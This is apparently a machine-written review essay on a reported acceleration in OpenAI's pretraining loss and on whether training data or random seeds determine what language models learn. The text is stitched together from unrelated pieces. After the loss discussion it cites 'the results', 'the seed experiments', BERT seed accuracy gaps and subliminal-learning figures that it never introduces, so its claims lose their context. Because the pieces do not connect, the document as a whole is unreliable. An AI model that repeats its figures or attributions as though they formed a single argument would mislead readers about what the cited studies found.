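*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the rapid fall began with GPT-5.3.

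The Chinchilla formula would not predict an acceleration from steady growth in data and model size, because each further reduction in loss requires a larger increase in data or model size than the last. An acceleration could come from faster growth in data and model size, better data or better methods.

Part of it could also come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the set of unseen code is small. Newer models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on this test. But Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and other material were closely correlated across open models, so testing on code rather than other text may matter little.

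In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If this is right, the recent rate of progress reflects a backlog and may not last.

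OpenAI's loss figures cannot show how much of the acceleration came from data. The closest estimate is from Patel and Han, whose small training runs improved more with newer data than with newer model recipes. Their estimate ends in 2025, before the acceleration. They also think it understates the value of better methods, which contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, and they think data quality may matter less for larger models.

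The results do support part of the data-centred view. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and the sum of their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so a corpus that was better with one recipe was usually better with the others.

### Whether data still set the limits

A defender of the data-centred view can reply that the training data determine how much difference seeds and architectures can make. The seed experiments fit this view well. Among the 100 BERT models, accuracy varied by 1.2 points on questions like those in training and by 66 points on swapped sentences. The speech models also agreed closely on familiar recordings and diverged on unfamiliar ones. Chance has little effect when the training data cover the test cases, but otherwise several rules fit the training examples equally well, and something other than the data has to determine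 which one the model learns.

The question-formation experiments suggest that data also affect how likely a model is to learn the hierarchical rule. Almost no model learned it when the data contained few hierarchical sentences, and most did when there were more. But some models learned the linear rule even when every sentence favoured the hierarchical one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggests that those sentences may not have been diverse enough. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be refuted if every remaining difference between seeds counts as proof that the data were insufficient. Researchers could test it by adding more varied sentences that only the hierarchical rule handles correctly, which should eliminate the differences between seeds if the explanation is right.

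Subliminal learning is harder to explain by dataset properties. When a Pythia teacher and student had pretrained on the same text in the same order, the typical gain was 35.3 points if they also shared their initial parameters and 1.9 if they did not. This difference comes from the models' random initial parameters, so more coverage or cleaner labels would not remove it.
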